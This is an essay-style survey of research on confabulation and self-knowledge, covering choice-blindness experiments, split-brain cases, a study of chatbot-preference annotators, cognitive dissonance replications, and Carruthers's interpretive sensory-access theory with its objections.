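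Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences in a new set of explanations. Eighty participants each explained six choices of faces, three of them swapped. After excluding noticed swaps and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns. They measured the complexity of the language and looked for features that other researchers had found in lies.

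Two differences appeared, both when the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words about real choices and 7.8 per cent of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7 and 3.7 per cent respectively. But the researchers made about fifty comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold two or three would be significant by chance. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005.

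The failure to find differences is informative because the method was sensitive enough to detect them. It found more than twenty differences between men and women in the same explanations. Johansson and colleagues admit that a statistical test can't confirm that two groups are the same, but they had expected huge differences.

In 2005 they had raised the radical possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting needs to be argued for. The similarity of the explanations doesn't show that confabulation is the norm. In both conditions, people held a photograph while they talked, and they probably described what they saw. Someone who really chose a woman for her eyes can look at the picture and truthfully say so, and someone holding the wrong picture can give the same explanation even though it is false.

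### Moral attitudes and later preferences

Few people have much at stake in which of two strangers looks nicer, so the same group at Lund University tried the method on moral and political opinions, using a questionnaire that secretly changed after people had filled it in. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time, a higher rate than for faces. Some who missed a change defended the reverse of the position they had taken on a contested issue.

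Accepting a swap can also change what people prefer afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites findings that people like the rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as their own choice. Wu describes two studies from the Lund group in which the effect went further. In one, swapped preferences for faces carried over into later choices, and in the other, reversed political answers shifted voting intentions.

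These later effects make it harder to say when a report is false. Suppose a man rates a tax policy favourably, the form changes his answer to an unfavourable one, and he then argues against the policy and intends to vote against it. He is wrong to say that he opposed it all along, but he may be right that he opposes it now, because defending the changed answer can help to create that attitude.

### Annotators who compared chatbot answers

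Chatbot developers pay people to compare pairs of answers and use their preferences in fine-tuning. Wu, who also tested language models, ran a version of the card swap on 50 such annotators, recruited online. Each annotator read 20 pairs of answers and picked the better answer in each pair. On half of the trials, a second page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the annotator to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the answer shown was the one the annotator had rejected.

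Annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people caught none. One annotator had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The annotator praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

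This was not the typical response. The table sorts the 200 justifications by the answer they were about.

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did the sorting, followed by a manual check, and Wu acknowledges that independent human coders would make the sorting more reliable. If the sorting is roughly right, more people justified their real choice than the swapped one. Wu interprets this as implicit detection, in which some trace of the original choice shaped the justification although the annotator never identified the swap. A simpler explanation is that people who trusted the heading saw no need to reread the answer and wrote down what they remembered. They would then have missed the swap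 but still reported on their real choices.

Many of the annotators may also have had only weak preferences. Their choices matched the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who thought two answers were about equally good could defend either one without contradicting a strong preference.

### Split-brain patients

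In the swap experiments, information about the real choice might still be in the person's mind. Gazzaniga's split-brain patients, such as the man who explained why he had laughed, are a clearer case of invention, because the speaking half of the brain never had the information. These patients had split-brain surgery to treat severe epilepsy. Each half of the brain receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, so when a patient stares at a dot, a word flashed briefly to the left of it reaches only the right half. Gazzaniga used this to show an instruction or a picture to one half alone.

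In a well-known test, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a split-brain patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, which could not speak. The patient then pointed to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand picked a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half mainly controls, picked a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

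He could see that his hand was on the shovel, so he was right about what he had chosen and wrong only about the reason. His answer shows that a person can fluently explain his own choice without access to what led to it, and without noticing that anything is missing. Carruthers uses cases like this to argue that people interpret themselves.

The implications for healthy people are much less clear. Surgery had cut the main route by which information about the snow could have reached the patient's speech, a route that healthy people still have. Such patients are also few, and years of seizures may have changed how their brains were organised before surgery. Johansson and colleagues raised a related problem in 2006. Patients with neurological syndromes often say things so detached from their situation that anyone can tell something is wrong. Healthy people's explanations are plausible, so researchers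 need another way to tell which are confabulated. The swap experiments were meant to provide one.

### Invention or a mixture of evidence

After a swap, healthy people may invent their whole explanation from what is in front of them, as the patient did, or they may combine some internal evidence about their choice with evidence from the outcome. If they combine the two, they go wrong when the internal evidence is weak and the outcome is misleading.

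Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure the internal evidence directly. Thirty participants looked at overlapping images of a face and a spiral and chose which to attend to. One image faded as the other became clearer, so the researchers could use the rhythm of electrical activity on a participant's scalp to estimate which image she was attending to, and how strongly. After five seconds, the screen showed one image as feedback about her choice. In 75 per cent of trials it was the image the computer had identified, and in the rest it was the other one. She then reported which image she had chosen and how confident she was.

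Reports matched the computer's reading 71 per cent of the time after true feedback and 57 per cent after false feedback. They also matched it more often when the brain signal strongly favoured one image, whichever feedback people had seen. If people had invented their reports from the feedback alone, the strength of the signal shouldn't have mattered.

After true feedback, people's confident reports were more accurate than their hesitant ones. But after false feedback, confident reports matched the computer's reading 46 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for hesitant ones. These confident errors were most common when the signal was weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that when internal evidence is poor, people rely on the false feedback instead and become sure of the wrong answer.

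But mistakes by the computer could produce much of this pattern. In the trials used to train it, the computer correctly identified the image a participant was attending to only about 78 per cent of the time. Suppose a participant always reports truthfully, and is more confident when the feedback agrees with her. She attends to the face, but the computer wrongly identifies the spiral. On a trial meant to have false feedback, the screen shows the other image, the face. She confidently reports the face, and the analysis counts this as a confident confabulation.

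However, the computer's mistakes can't explain the drop from 71 to 57 per cent. The researchers had chosen in advance which trials would have false feedback, so the computer should have misread people equally often in both conditions. They also checked practice trials, where they had told people what to attend to, and found that the signal was about as strong when the computer was wrong as when it was right. The finding that people combine two kinds of evidence is therefore more secure than the finding about confidence.

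Even so, combining them need not be confabulation. The researchers had warned these participants, unlike those in the card experiment, that the feedback was sometimes deceptive. But it was usually right, so someone unsure which image she had attended to would be sensible to trust it, and she might know that she was doing so.

The mixed account also fits the other experiments better. If people invented everything, nobody holding a solemn face would have mentioned a smile, and a third of the annotators' justifications wouldn't have matched the answers they originally chose. It could also explain why people notice more changes to their moral opinions than to their choices of faces, since they probably have more internal evidence about what they think is right.

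### People who notice and say nothing

Some participants may know about the swap and keep quiet. In Wu's experiment, nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for a sign of detection that didn't depend on people speaking up. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with arousal and surprise.

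Sixty-four people took part in two experiments, one with colour photographs and one with faces. Participants saw the swapped picture on a computer, without any sleight of hand, for five seconds before they were asked to explain their choice. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. Some also said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of covert detection and suggest that people hesitate to report what they have noticed, for social or other reasons.

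The admissions are more direct evidence for this than the pupil dilation. A person's pupils may widen because a picture is unexpected, even if she never thinks that it isn't the one she chose. Comparisons between kinds of swapped trial were also weak, because only 11 people in the first experiment had usable data for swaps they failed to report. And a swap is easier to suspect on a computer screen than in a card trick, where trusting your memory means believing that a photograph has changed in someone's hand.

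Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment showed that participants were not simply afraid to speak up. Many were surprised to learn about the trick, and some could hardly believe it. It is hard to see why someone who had noticed the swap would tell an interviewer that she would have noticed one, and then act astonished. Participants probably did notice some of the swaps they didn't report, and more in some designs than in others, but they are unlikely to have noticed them all.

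Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people notice a swap. Rebouillat and colleagues describe a study in which people noticed many more swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent or was struggling with a faulty computer. The participants presumably had the same access to their own choices either way, but they were more willing to believe that someone had handed them the wrong thing when they had reason to doubt the experimenter.

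### Memory, attention and introspection

To notice a swap, a participant has to take in the face she chooses, remember it for two seconds, look properly at the one she receives and compare the two. She can fail at any of these steps even if her introspection is working. Psychologists already knew that people miss large changes to a scene when something briefly blocks their view. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues listed several explanations of this kind, including poor encoding of the faces, forgetting and a failure to compare them, but did not conclude which was correct.

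A friend looking over a person's shoulder could see which photograph she pointed to, and could notice or miss the swap for the same reasons she could. Missing it therefore doesn't show that she lacked privileged access to her decision when she made it. She may have known which face she preferred as she pointed, then lost that knowledge before she picked up the card. In a later study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice in a final memory test. This fits the idea that the outcome replaces the memory of the choice, but it can't show what people knew when they chose.

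The explanations are harder to attribute to poor memory. A participant who has forgotten which face she chose has probably also forgotten why, but she could say that she isn't sure. Most people gave a reason instead, and participants failed to give one no more often than when they explained a real choice. Forgetting can explain why they lacked the information, but not why they didn't notice that they lacked it.

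## Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access theory

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argued that people always work out their own attitudes from evidence, quickly and without realising it, by turning their capacity for mindreading on themselves. If he is right, we should expect the mistakes people made in the swap experiments. He developed the idea into the ISA theory in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011).

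The theory mainly concerns current thoughts, such as judging that it's late, wanting a drink or deciding to leave. In the book's preface, Carruthers sets aside knowledge of one's own character and abilities, because everyone accepts that it is hard to acquire. He also says little about the beliefs and intentions that people keep while asleep, which almost everyone in the field thinks people know through related current thoughts.

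### One faculty with only sensory evidence

According to Carruthers, people use a single mindreading faculty to understand both themselves and others. It applies the same tacit principles in both cases, for example that people know about what they have seen and that their choices reflect their preferences. He compares this faculty to the ability to estimate number, which people can apply to objects they see, sounds they hear or taps of their own fingers. Using three kinds of evidence doesn't imply three separate abilities, because the result is always an estimate of number. In the same way, a person can use private evidence about herself, such as bodily sensations, without having a second faculty for self-knowledge.

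The theory doesn't depend on any particular account of how mindreading works. Rimkevičius (2020) points out in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* that people might apply a theory of how minds work, simulate one another, rely on innate knowledge, or do some of each.

The mindreading faculty receives only sensory information that the brain broadcasts globally. Global broadcast makes the sensory information that a person is attending to available to many mental systems at once. This includes what she sees and hears and what she feels in her body, as well as her mental images and inner speech. Carruthers treats images and inner speech as ordinary sensory input with an internal cause, because imagery and perception use the same brain mechanisms. The brain doesn't broadcast judgements and decisions themselves, so the faculty has to infer them from the sensory events that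 accompany them.

People's access to all their judgements, decisions and beliefs is therefore interpretive. In a passage Alex Byrne quotes in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers defines an interpretive process as one that draws on information about a person's circumstances, her recent behaviour or the rest of her recent mental life. Direct access, which Carruthers calls "transparent access", would need no such information.

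Interpretation can be reliable, since people interpret what their friends say all day and are usually right. Neither direct nor privileged access guarantees accuracy. Carruthers expects people to have more evidence about themselves than about others, but he doesn't assume this always makes them more accurate about themselves.

A person has privileged access to her own inner speech, since nobody else can hear it. But Carruthers denies that she has privileged access to her beliefs, because a friend who heard her say the same sentences aloud could infer those beliefs.

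### Sensations and feelings

The theory's main claim doesn't apply to sensory states. When a woman sees someone smile, her mindreading faculty receives the visual information it needs to interpret the smile. If the faculty also has the concept of seeing, it can produce the judgement that she is seeing someone smile without any information about her circumstances or behaviour.

In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne says that Carruthers makes this sound too easy. The faculty receives information about the world, such as that there is a red tomato nearby. But the woman might know this because she is holding the tomato with her eyes shut, so it doesn't follow that she sees it. Carruthers answers that the faculty can recognise seeing from features of the visual information itself. Byrne finds his remarks insightful but thinks serious difficulties remain.

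Carruthers also accepts that people have direct access to some affect, meaning feelings such as wanting, liking and displeasure. As Rimkevičius explains Carruthers's view, people can tell whether a feeling is good or bad and what it is about, but they can be mistaken about which features of the thing produced it. For example, a woman may know directly that a hotel appeals to her, yet think that the lobby attracts her when it is really the smell of coffee.

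Emotions such as guilt and resentment are harder to tell apart, and Carruthers thinks people use several kinds of sensory evidence to do it. He gives little weight to gut feelings, since it is unclear whether each emotion has its own pattern of them. Posture and slight facial movements may be better evidence, because they differ between emotions and people can feel them. He also suggests that concepts such as "wrong" or "threatening" become part of what a person perceives or imagines, much as people see an object as a car. If someone remembers a colleague's remark and it strikes her as wrong, she can easily tell that she is angry.

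### How a person learns what she believes

Suppose someone asks a woman whether she believes that whales are mammals. On the account that Carruthers gives in his reply to Fernández, she comes to know her own belief in roughly this way:

1. She asks her memory about whales, and not about herself.
2. Her memory supplies the information that whales are mammals.
3. Her speech system turns this information into a sentence. Because the question was about her beliefs, the sentence is "I believe that whales are mammals."
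4. She hears herself say this, aloud or in inner speech.
5. Her mindreading and language faculties interpret the sentence as a sincere statement, and she comes to believe that she believes that whales are mammals.

People can answer a question from memory without having stored the answer. Most have never considered whether there are clowns on Jupiter, but they can immediately work out from what they know that there are none.

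On Carruthers's account, the woman reports her belief before she forms any belief about having it. Speech usually starts from people's beliefs about the world, along with many other influences, and doesn't require them to have beliefs about their own beliefs. He points out that a report is an action, not a mental state like knowledge. Anyone who thinks the knowledge comes before the report has to explain how the person acquired it.

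On outward-looking accounts of self-knowledge, a person answers "do I believe that P?" by considering whether P. Carruthers agrees with these accounts up to the third step, but he denies that the person already has self-knowledge at that point.

This means that an ordinary self-report can be well grounded even though the speaker made it without any self-knowledge. If the woman had whales stored in her memory as fish, she would have said she believed they were fish. The ISA theory therefore doesn't imply that every self-report is a confabulation. But it does imply that she will probably misread herself if something other than her belief shapes the sentence, because she has no separate access to the belief to check the sentence against.

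The same process can work when nobody has asked a question. A sentence in inner speech, such as "I need to go to the bank", can be ambiguous, yet people hardly ever wonder which kind of bank they meant. Carruthers suggests that the thought behind the sentence has already activated the concept of a financial institution or of a riverside, so that concept comes to mind first when the person interprets her own words.

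### Why interpretation feels direct

If people always interpret themselves, they seem not to notice. Carruthers explains this by proposing that the mindreading faculty contains two rules, which may be innate or learned:

- If someone thinks that she is in a mental state, then she is in that state.
- If she thinks that she is not in a mental state, then she is not in it.

These are useful shortcuts for understanding other people. When a man says he wants to leave, a listener who thinks he is sincere can conclude that he does, without investigating whether he has misunderstood himself. This usually saves effort and loses little accuracy.

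The rules have a different effect when someone applies them to herself. If she asks whether she could be wrong that she wants to leave, she starts from the fact that she thinks she wants to, and concludes from the first rule that she does. If she asks whether she has a desire that she thinks she lacks, she concludes from the second rule that she doesn't. To accept that she could be mistaken, she has to consider something outside the rules, such as self-deception or the findings of psychology.

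The rules also stop people from checking their interpretations of their own speech. When someone listens to another person, she quickly forms a first impression of what he thinks, but she knows that people can lie or hide their motives. If the evidence for this impression is weak, another interpretation seems possible, or a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, she considers the matter more carefully. She may then become aware that she is interpreting him.

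When a person interprets her own speech, the mindreading faculty operates as if it had direct access to her mind, so it sends no signal to slow down, and her first interpretation nearly always stands. Carruthers thinks this happens even to people who know the psychological research, because they seldom have it in mind when they are talking. It would also explain why people in the swap experiments were satisfied with their answers. A man who heard himself say he had chosen a woman for her dark hair would have had no reason to question it.

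The evidence for the two rules is mostly indirect. Carruthers infers them from what would make a mindreading faculty efficient. He also looked at the history of Western philosophy and consulted experts on the philosophies of ancient China and India. He found sceptics about the physical world in many cultures, but none about people's knowledge of their own minds. But philosophers may not be representative of people in general. Dominic Murphy, a philosopher otherwise sympathetic to the theory, objected that ordinary people often ask one another, "Is that what you really want?" Carruthers replied that this question challenges a speaker's sincerity, not her self-knowledge.

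Byrne raises a different problem in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The rules might explain why people think they can't be wrong about their own minds, but most people have no opinion about whether their access involves interpretation. At best, then, the rules can be used to answer the objection that self-knowledge feels direct, but they don't give us a reason to believe the theory.

### Essays against one's own opinion

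Carruthers's main illustration of the evidence is a group of experiments on cognitive dissonance. Researchers ask students who oppose higher tuition fees to write an essay in favour of raising fees. The researchers know the students' opinions from a survey some weeks earlier, or assume them because almost everyone in the group agrees.

In the free-choice condition, the experimenter leads students to feel that writing the essay is up to them, for example by having them sign a statement that reads, "I freely agree to participate in this experiment." In the no-choice condition, the experimenter gives students the impression that they have little choice, perhaps by pointing out that they have already agreed to take part. Afterwards, all the students answer a questionnaire about fees.

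According to Carruthers, usually only the free-choice students change their answers. They report weaker opposition to higher fees, or even some support. The arguments in their essays are no better than those of the no-choice students, so argument quality can't explain the difference.

He adds findings about what drives the change. Elliot and Devine reported in 1994 that people who freely write such an essay feel bad, and feel better as soon as they express an opinion closer to the one they argued for. Scher and Cooper found in 1989 that people also changed their reported attitudes after arguing for something they did believe, if they were led to think that their essay would have bad consequences. This suggests that people are troubled by having done something harmful, even when what they argued is consistent with what they believe.

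The third finding is that people use the first means of relief they are offered. Simon and colleagues (1995) and Gosling and colleagues (2006) asked people several questions whose answers could make what they had done seem less bad. If the first question asked how important the issue was, people said it mattered little, although they had rated it highly important weeks earlier. They then reported that they opposed higher fees as much as ever and were highly responsible for writing the essay.

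Carruthers explains these results as follows. The student feels bad because her mindreading faculty classifies her essay as something bad that she freely chose to do. When she reaches the questionnaire, she mentally rehearses possible answers and has a feeling about each. "Strongly opposed" feels bad, because it makes the essay look like a betrayal of her own opinion. "Slightly in favour" feels better, so she chooses it. She then interprets this answer as sincere and comes to believe that she is slightly in favour of higher fees, although she has remained opposed to them throughout. The essay no longer seems so bad, and the unpleasant feeling goes away.

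He argues that this couldn't happen if people had direct access to their beliefs. A question about fees should bring the student's real opinion to mind. If she knew that opinion directly while expressing a different one, she would know she was lying, which should make her feel worse.

Murphy suggested that the students may have changed their minds. They would then be wrong about what had caused the change, but right about their current opinion. Carruthers replied that the order of the questions makes this unlikely. Students who first had the chance to dismiss the issue as unimportant went on to report their old opinion, so they hadn't changed their minds before they were asked. Being asked the question would have had to destroy one belief and create another, and nobody had described a mechanism that could do this.

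But Carruthers's own account comes close to describing one. If rehearsing an answer can make it feel right, this feeling might also lead the student to believe it. Her report would then be true by the time she gave it. To find out, researchers would need to see whether the new opinion guides what she does later, such as how she votes if the students hold a vote on fees.

A larger problem is that free choice may have no effect. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They based the replication on a 1983 study by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each condition. That study found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), whereas typical effects in social psychology are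 about 0.3 to 0.4.

Vaidis and colleagues had participants write either an essay against their own opinion, with high or low choice, or a neutral essay with high choice. They found no significant difference in attitude between the high-choice and low-choice groups who argued against their opinion. However, people who argued against their opinion differed significantly from those who wrote a neutral essay.

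In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the second result tends to support the core hypothesis of dissonance theory. But Vaidis says the overall results call into question whether experiments of this kind provide robust evidence for dissonance.

The results are awkward for Carruthers, who had called the effects "generally robust" and said that only free-choice students change their answers. On his explanation, the student feels bad because she thinks she freely did something wrong. Perhaps people in the low-choice group also felt they could have refused. A simpler explanation of why both groups differed from the people who wrote a neutral essay is that thinking of arguments for the other side may have persuaded some of them. If so, they reported their new opinions correctly.

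The finding that people use the first means of relief they are offered would be harder to explain this way, and the replication's three conditions didn't test it. However, Vaidis and colleagues list Simon's 1995 study and Elliot and Devine's among the studies that used groups of around 20 people and reported very large effects. Until larger studies confirm these findings, the essay experiments are much weaker evidence for the ISA theory than they seemed in 2011.

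### Predictions that could refute the theory

Carruthers argues that the ISA theory explains the evidence as a whole better than its rivals do, and he accepts that new discoveries could overturn it. Rimkevičius lists six predictions from Carruthers's 2011 book that distinguish the theory from those rivals. One concerns metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

| Subject | Prediction | What would count against it |
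|---|---|---|
| Sensory cues | People attribute attitudes to themselves only when they have a sensory cue | Someone knows her attitude without any such cue |
| Development | Children learn to attribute a mental state to themselves and to others together | Children can do one but not the other |
| Impairment | Self-knowledge and mindreading are impaired together | Someone loses one while the other remains intact |
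| Metacognition | Without training, people monitor their attitudes unreliably and control them only indirectly | Untrained people monitor or control their attitudes directly and well |
| Misleading cues | Cues that would mislead people about others also mislead them about themselves | People see through such cues in their own case |
| Other animals | A species that can attribute a mental state to others can attribute it to itself, and the reverse | A species can do only one |

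Carruthers's theory predicts that no impairment will leave people unable to know their own attitudes while they still read other people normally. If one did, self-knowledge would seem to depend on something besides mindreading. Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, looks like an example. Carruthers replies that it probably involves a fault in the mechanism that gives people access to whether they feel good or bad. This fits his exemption for feelings, but it means that evidence against the theory would have to come from attitudes such as beliefs and decisions.

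Autism provides a more direct test. Carruthers and his colleagues reported in 2019 that, among both autistic and non-autistic people, those who did worse at mindreading also did worse at explicit metacognition tasks, which require them to represent their own mental states. Performance on implicit tasks, which people may be able to do by responding to uncertainty without thinking about it as such, was unrelated to mindreading and unimpaired in autism. A single faculty for understanding one's own mind and other people's would explain this pattern. But the correlation might instead arise because the explicit tasks and the mindreading tasks share some other demand, such as skill with language.

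In a stranger case, both of a patient's hands made inappropriate movements, but the patient claimed to have intended only the right hand's. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that the ISA theory can't explain this, because a mindreading fault should affect reports about both hands. Rimkevičius concedes that the case is difficult but doubts that theories with a separate faculty for self-knowledge can explain it any better.

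The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has challenged the prediction about sensory cues. Participants in his studies carry a beeper that goes off at random, and they describe what was in their minds just before each beep. Some report thinking a definite thought without any words or images. Carruthers responds that they may have forgotten a fleeting image, or that the beep may have interfered with their memory of it. He also points out that such reports are inconsistent and that some people later withdraw them. His explanation may be correct, but evidence against the prediction would be hard to find if researchers can always assume that someone had a cue and forgot it.

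On metacognition, Carruthers thinks people mostly control their minds by doing things, such as repeating a phrase they want to remember. They use clues, such as how easily the phrase comes to mind, to judge whether they have learned it. Rimkevičius also cites eleven studies in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to entertain themselves with their own thoughts. Most people found this unpleasant and had trouble concentrating, and some gave themselves mild electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. This suggests that people control their thoughts poorly, but not that they fail to know what they are thinking.

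The split-brain and swap experiments support the prediction about misleading cues. There is less evidence that such cues lead people to think they made a decision when they made none. Carruthers relied heavily on two experiments from the 1990s, and critics found serious problems with both. Better studies have since found that people sometimes deny making a decision that they did make. As Rimkevičius acknowledges, these studies don't show that people also believe they made decisions they never made.

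The evidence from children is mixed. In verbal tests, they begin to understand both their own false beliefs and other people's at about age four. Non-verbal studies suggested that infants already understand other people's false beliefs, although some attempts to replicate these studies have failed. If the studies are right, children understand others' false beliefs years before they have been shown to understand their own, which would be a problem for the prediction unless the difference comes from the tests. Carruthers himself argued in 2009 that evidence from child development couldn't help to settle the debate.

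Great apes may be the clearest exception. Two studies, from 2016 and 2017, suggest that they can understand when another individual has a false belief, but nobody has shown that they can attribute false beliefs to themselves. Rimkevičius argues that the important claim is that self-knowledge didn't evolve before mindreading, and that animals could have read other minds for some time before they applied mindreading to themselves. He also notes that Carruthers gave the evolutionary prediction less weight than the others.

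Rimkevičius concludes that the theory has held up well because its defenders can reasonably answer each challenge. But a theory that was supposed to make risky predictions should meet a higher standard. The answers about forgotten images and delayed evolution make it compatible with the evidence but don't show that it is correct.

### Conscious thoughts and conscious agency

Carruthers draws two radical conclusions. The first is that hardly any kinds of propositional attitude are ever conscious. This follows if an attitude is conscious only when its owner has direct access to it. When a woman silently tells herself "I'll take the train", the sentence is conscious because she hears it. But she learns of her decision only by interpreting the sentence, so the decision is not conscious. Feelings of wanting and liking may be among the few exceptions, since Carruthers thinks people have direct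 access to them.

The other conclusion is that there is no conscious agency. On this view, people still make decisions that cause their actions, but the decisions are never conscious. The woman's silent sentence may result from a decision she has already made. It may also help bring one about, because she may feel committed to a decision she thinks she has made. Carruthers believes philosophers urgently need to consider what this means for moral responsibility.

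Someone could accept the ISA theory but reject both conclusions by adopting a less demanding idea of consciousness. For example, they might count a decision as conscious if the person who made it can report it and take it into account when planning, even if that person learned of it through interpretation.

### Forerunners and later work

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne calls Carruthers the heir of Gilbert Ryle. Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out about themselves in the same way they find out about others. The two cases differ mainly in how much evidence is available, and sometimes an observer has the advantage. Ryle also counted inner speech, which he called "silent soliloquy", as evidence. But he is known for understanding mental states largely as dispositions to behave, whereas Carruthers assumes that beliefs are separate, structured brain states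 that cause such dispositions. Carruthers can therefore say that a student in an essay experiment still has her original belief while she sincerely reports another.

The self-perception theory that the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 is closer to the ISA theory. According to Bem, people often infer their attitudes from what they have done and the circumstances, just as an observer would. He used the theory to explain the dissonance experiments. A student who sees that she freely wrote an essay in favour of higher fees may conclude that she can't be strongly opposed to them.

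This explanation is simpler than Carruthers's, because the student doesn't have to feel bad or want relief. But it doesn't explain why people would stop reporting a changed opinion once they had dismissed the issue as unimportant. If free choice has no real effect, that counts against both explanations, since an observer would also learn less from an essay that someone had been told to write.

In 1993, the psychologist Alison Gopnik used evidence about child development to argue that people cannot introspect any of their mental states, including perceptions. In the preface published by the University of Maryland, Carruthers says this goes too far. He thinks Timothy Wilson and Daniel Wegner, who also emphasised interpretation, still allowed introspective access to too many kinds of thought. Among scientists, he regards Gazzaniga's view as the closest to his own, but he considers the evidence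 from split-brain patients too narrow to support it.

Since 2011, Carruthers has defended the theory against new rivals and tried to support it further. In *On knowing your own beliefs* (2013), he criticised two accounts on which believing something and knowing that one believes it are not fully separate states. One treats beliefs as dispositions, and the other distinguishes two systems of reasoning. In 2018, he proposed that curiosity is a basic attitude directed at a question, such as where the food is, and that it can motivate an animal or infant to search without any thought about its own ignorance. If he is right, searching for information isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

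In *The Centered Mind* (2015), his most ambitious addition to the theory, Carruthers argued that consciousness and working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, are based on the senses. If people think consciously only with images, inner speech and other sensory material, it is easier to see why they would have to interpret this material to learn about their attitudes. Rimkevičius reports that Carruthers supported the argument with studies in which sensory areas of the brain were consistently involved in working-memory tasks. But as the philosopher Wayne Wu had pointed out, such evidence can't show whether those areas hold and use the information themselves or only contribute causally to those processes.

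## Objections and rival accounts of self-knowledge

Most philosophers who know the research on confabulation accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but not that they always do. Carruthers argues for the stronger claim roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes attribute to themselves ordinary, current attitudes that they don't have.
2. They do this when they have cues that would also mislead them about someone else, which suggests that they are mindreading themselves.
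3. Anyone who thinks that people also have direct access to their attitudes must explain when they use it and when they interpret themselves instead.
4. Nobody has given an explanation that fits all the data.
5. So people always learn about their attitudes by interpretation.

Carruthers's conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because people could have direct access even if nobody can yet say when they use it. He offers the conclusion as the best explanation of the evidence, and adds that if two theories explain the evidence equally well, the one with a single mechanism is preferable.

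### Errors about current attitudes

Much of the evidence for step 1 concerns mistakes about causes and past choices rather than about current attitudes. The shoppers who favoured the rightmost stockings were wrong about what caused their preference. The people who explained a swapped photograph were wrong about a choice they had made seconds earlier, though they may have known what they were choosing at the time. Murphy, in his comments on Carruthers, says that the science shows dramatic ignorance of where our attitudes come from, but doesn't clearly show that we are wrong about which attitudes we have. He still supports the ISA theory because, given what cognitive science has found, he can't see what system could report directly on a person's beliefs.

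The essay experiments may not be the clear examples of error about a current belief that they were meant to be. The students may have changed their minds, and the large replication did not find the effect of free choice that Carruthers set out to explain.

Critics have proposed other reasons for the errors. Rey suggested that participants respond to pragmatic pressures, such as being expected to give a sensible answer. Carruthers replied, as Rimkevičius reports, that experimenters usually try hard to keep such pressures low. Sophie Keeling argued in 2018 that people confabulate because they want to meet an obligation they feel to know why they hold their attitudes and to cite good reasons for them. Rimkevičius answers that this desire could influence mindreading, so it is compatible with the ISA theory. He also doubts that it explains every case, since people misreport mere causes as well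 as reasons, and often make the same mistakes when explaining other people's behaviour.

Step 1 is therefore the weakest part of the argument. There is good evidence that people misreport causes and lose track of recent choices, but much less evidence that they misreport their current beliefs.

### Bias and method

Fernández questions whether the errors show that people use the same method on themselves and on others. People work out what a stranger believes by asking what best explains her words. But as Carruthers describes the essay experiments, the students gave the answer that made them feel better, which is not how people decide what a stranger believes. Fernández concludes that people may have a separate method for knowing their own beliefs, and that feelings can bias it.

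He adds that if the two methods were different, we would have no reason to expect the same errors from both. He also suggests a test. If arguing for a view makes people report that they hold it, defence lawyers should tend to report that their clients are innocent, which he would find surprising.

Carruthers replies that the student's bad feeling biases what she says, and that she then interprets her answer as she would interpret anyone else's. On his account, she doesn't treat the feeling as evidence of what she believes.

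This reply makes the theory consistent but weakens the experiments as evidence for step 2. The experiments record what the student said. Carruthers's explanation adds that she then believed it, and that she came to believe it by interpreting her own words. To show that she was misled in the way an observer would be, researchers would need evidence that she believed her answer and that her original opinion had survived.

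Fernández raised two further difficulties, the first about inner speech. He asks how anyone could know that she believes what she silently says unless she had often checked her inner speech against beliefs she knew in some other way. Carruthers answers that nobody makes such a check before learning what a friend thinks from what the friend says. In his view, if interpretation is generally reliable, its results count as knowledge, including when people interpret themselves. Philosophers who think that knowledge requires a reason to trust one's method will find this answer inadequate, but it applies the same standard to knowledge of oneself and of others.

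The other difficulty concerns suspended judgement. Fernández knows that he believes neither that the number of stars is even nor that it is odd. He has said neither thing to himself, so he seems to have nothing to interpret. Carruthers could adapt his account of how people answer questions about their beliefs. On this version, a person searches her memory for the answer, finds none, and says "I have no idea", which she can then interpret. But she may notice the failure before she says anything, and the ISA theory would then need a feeling or some other sensory cue to explain how she noticed.

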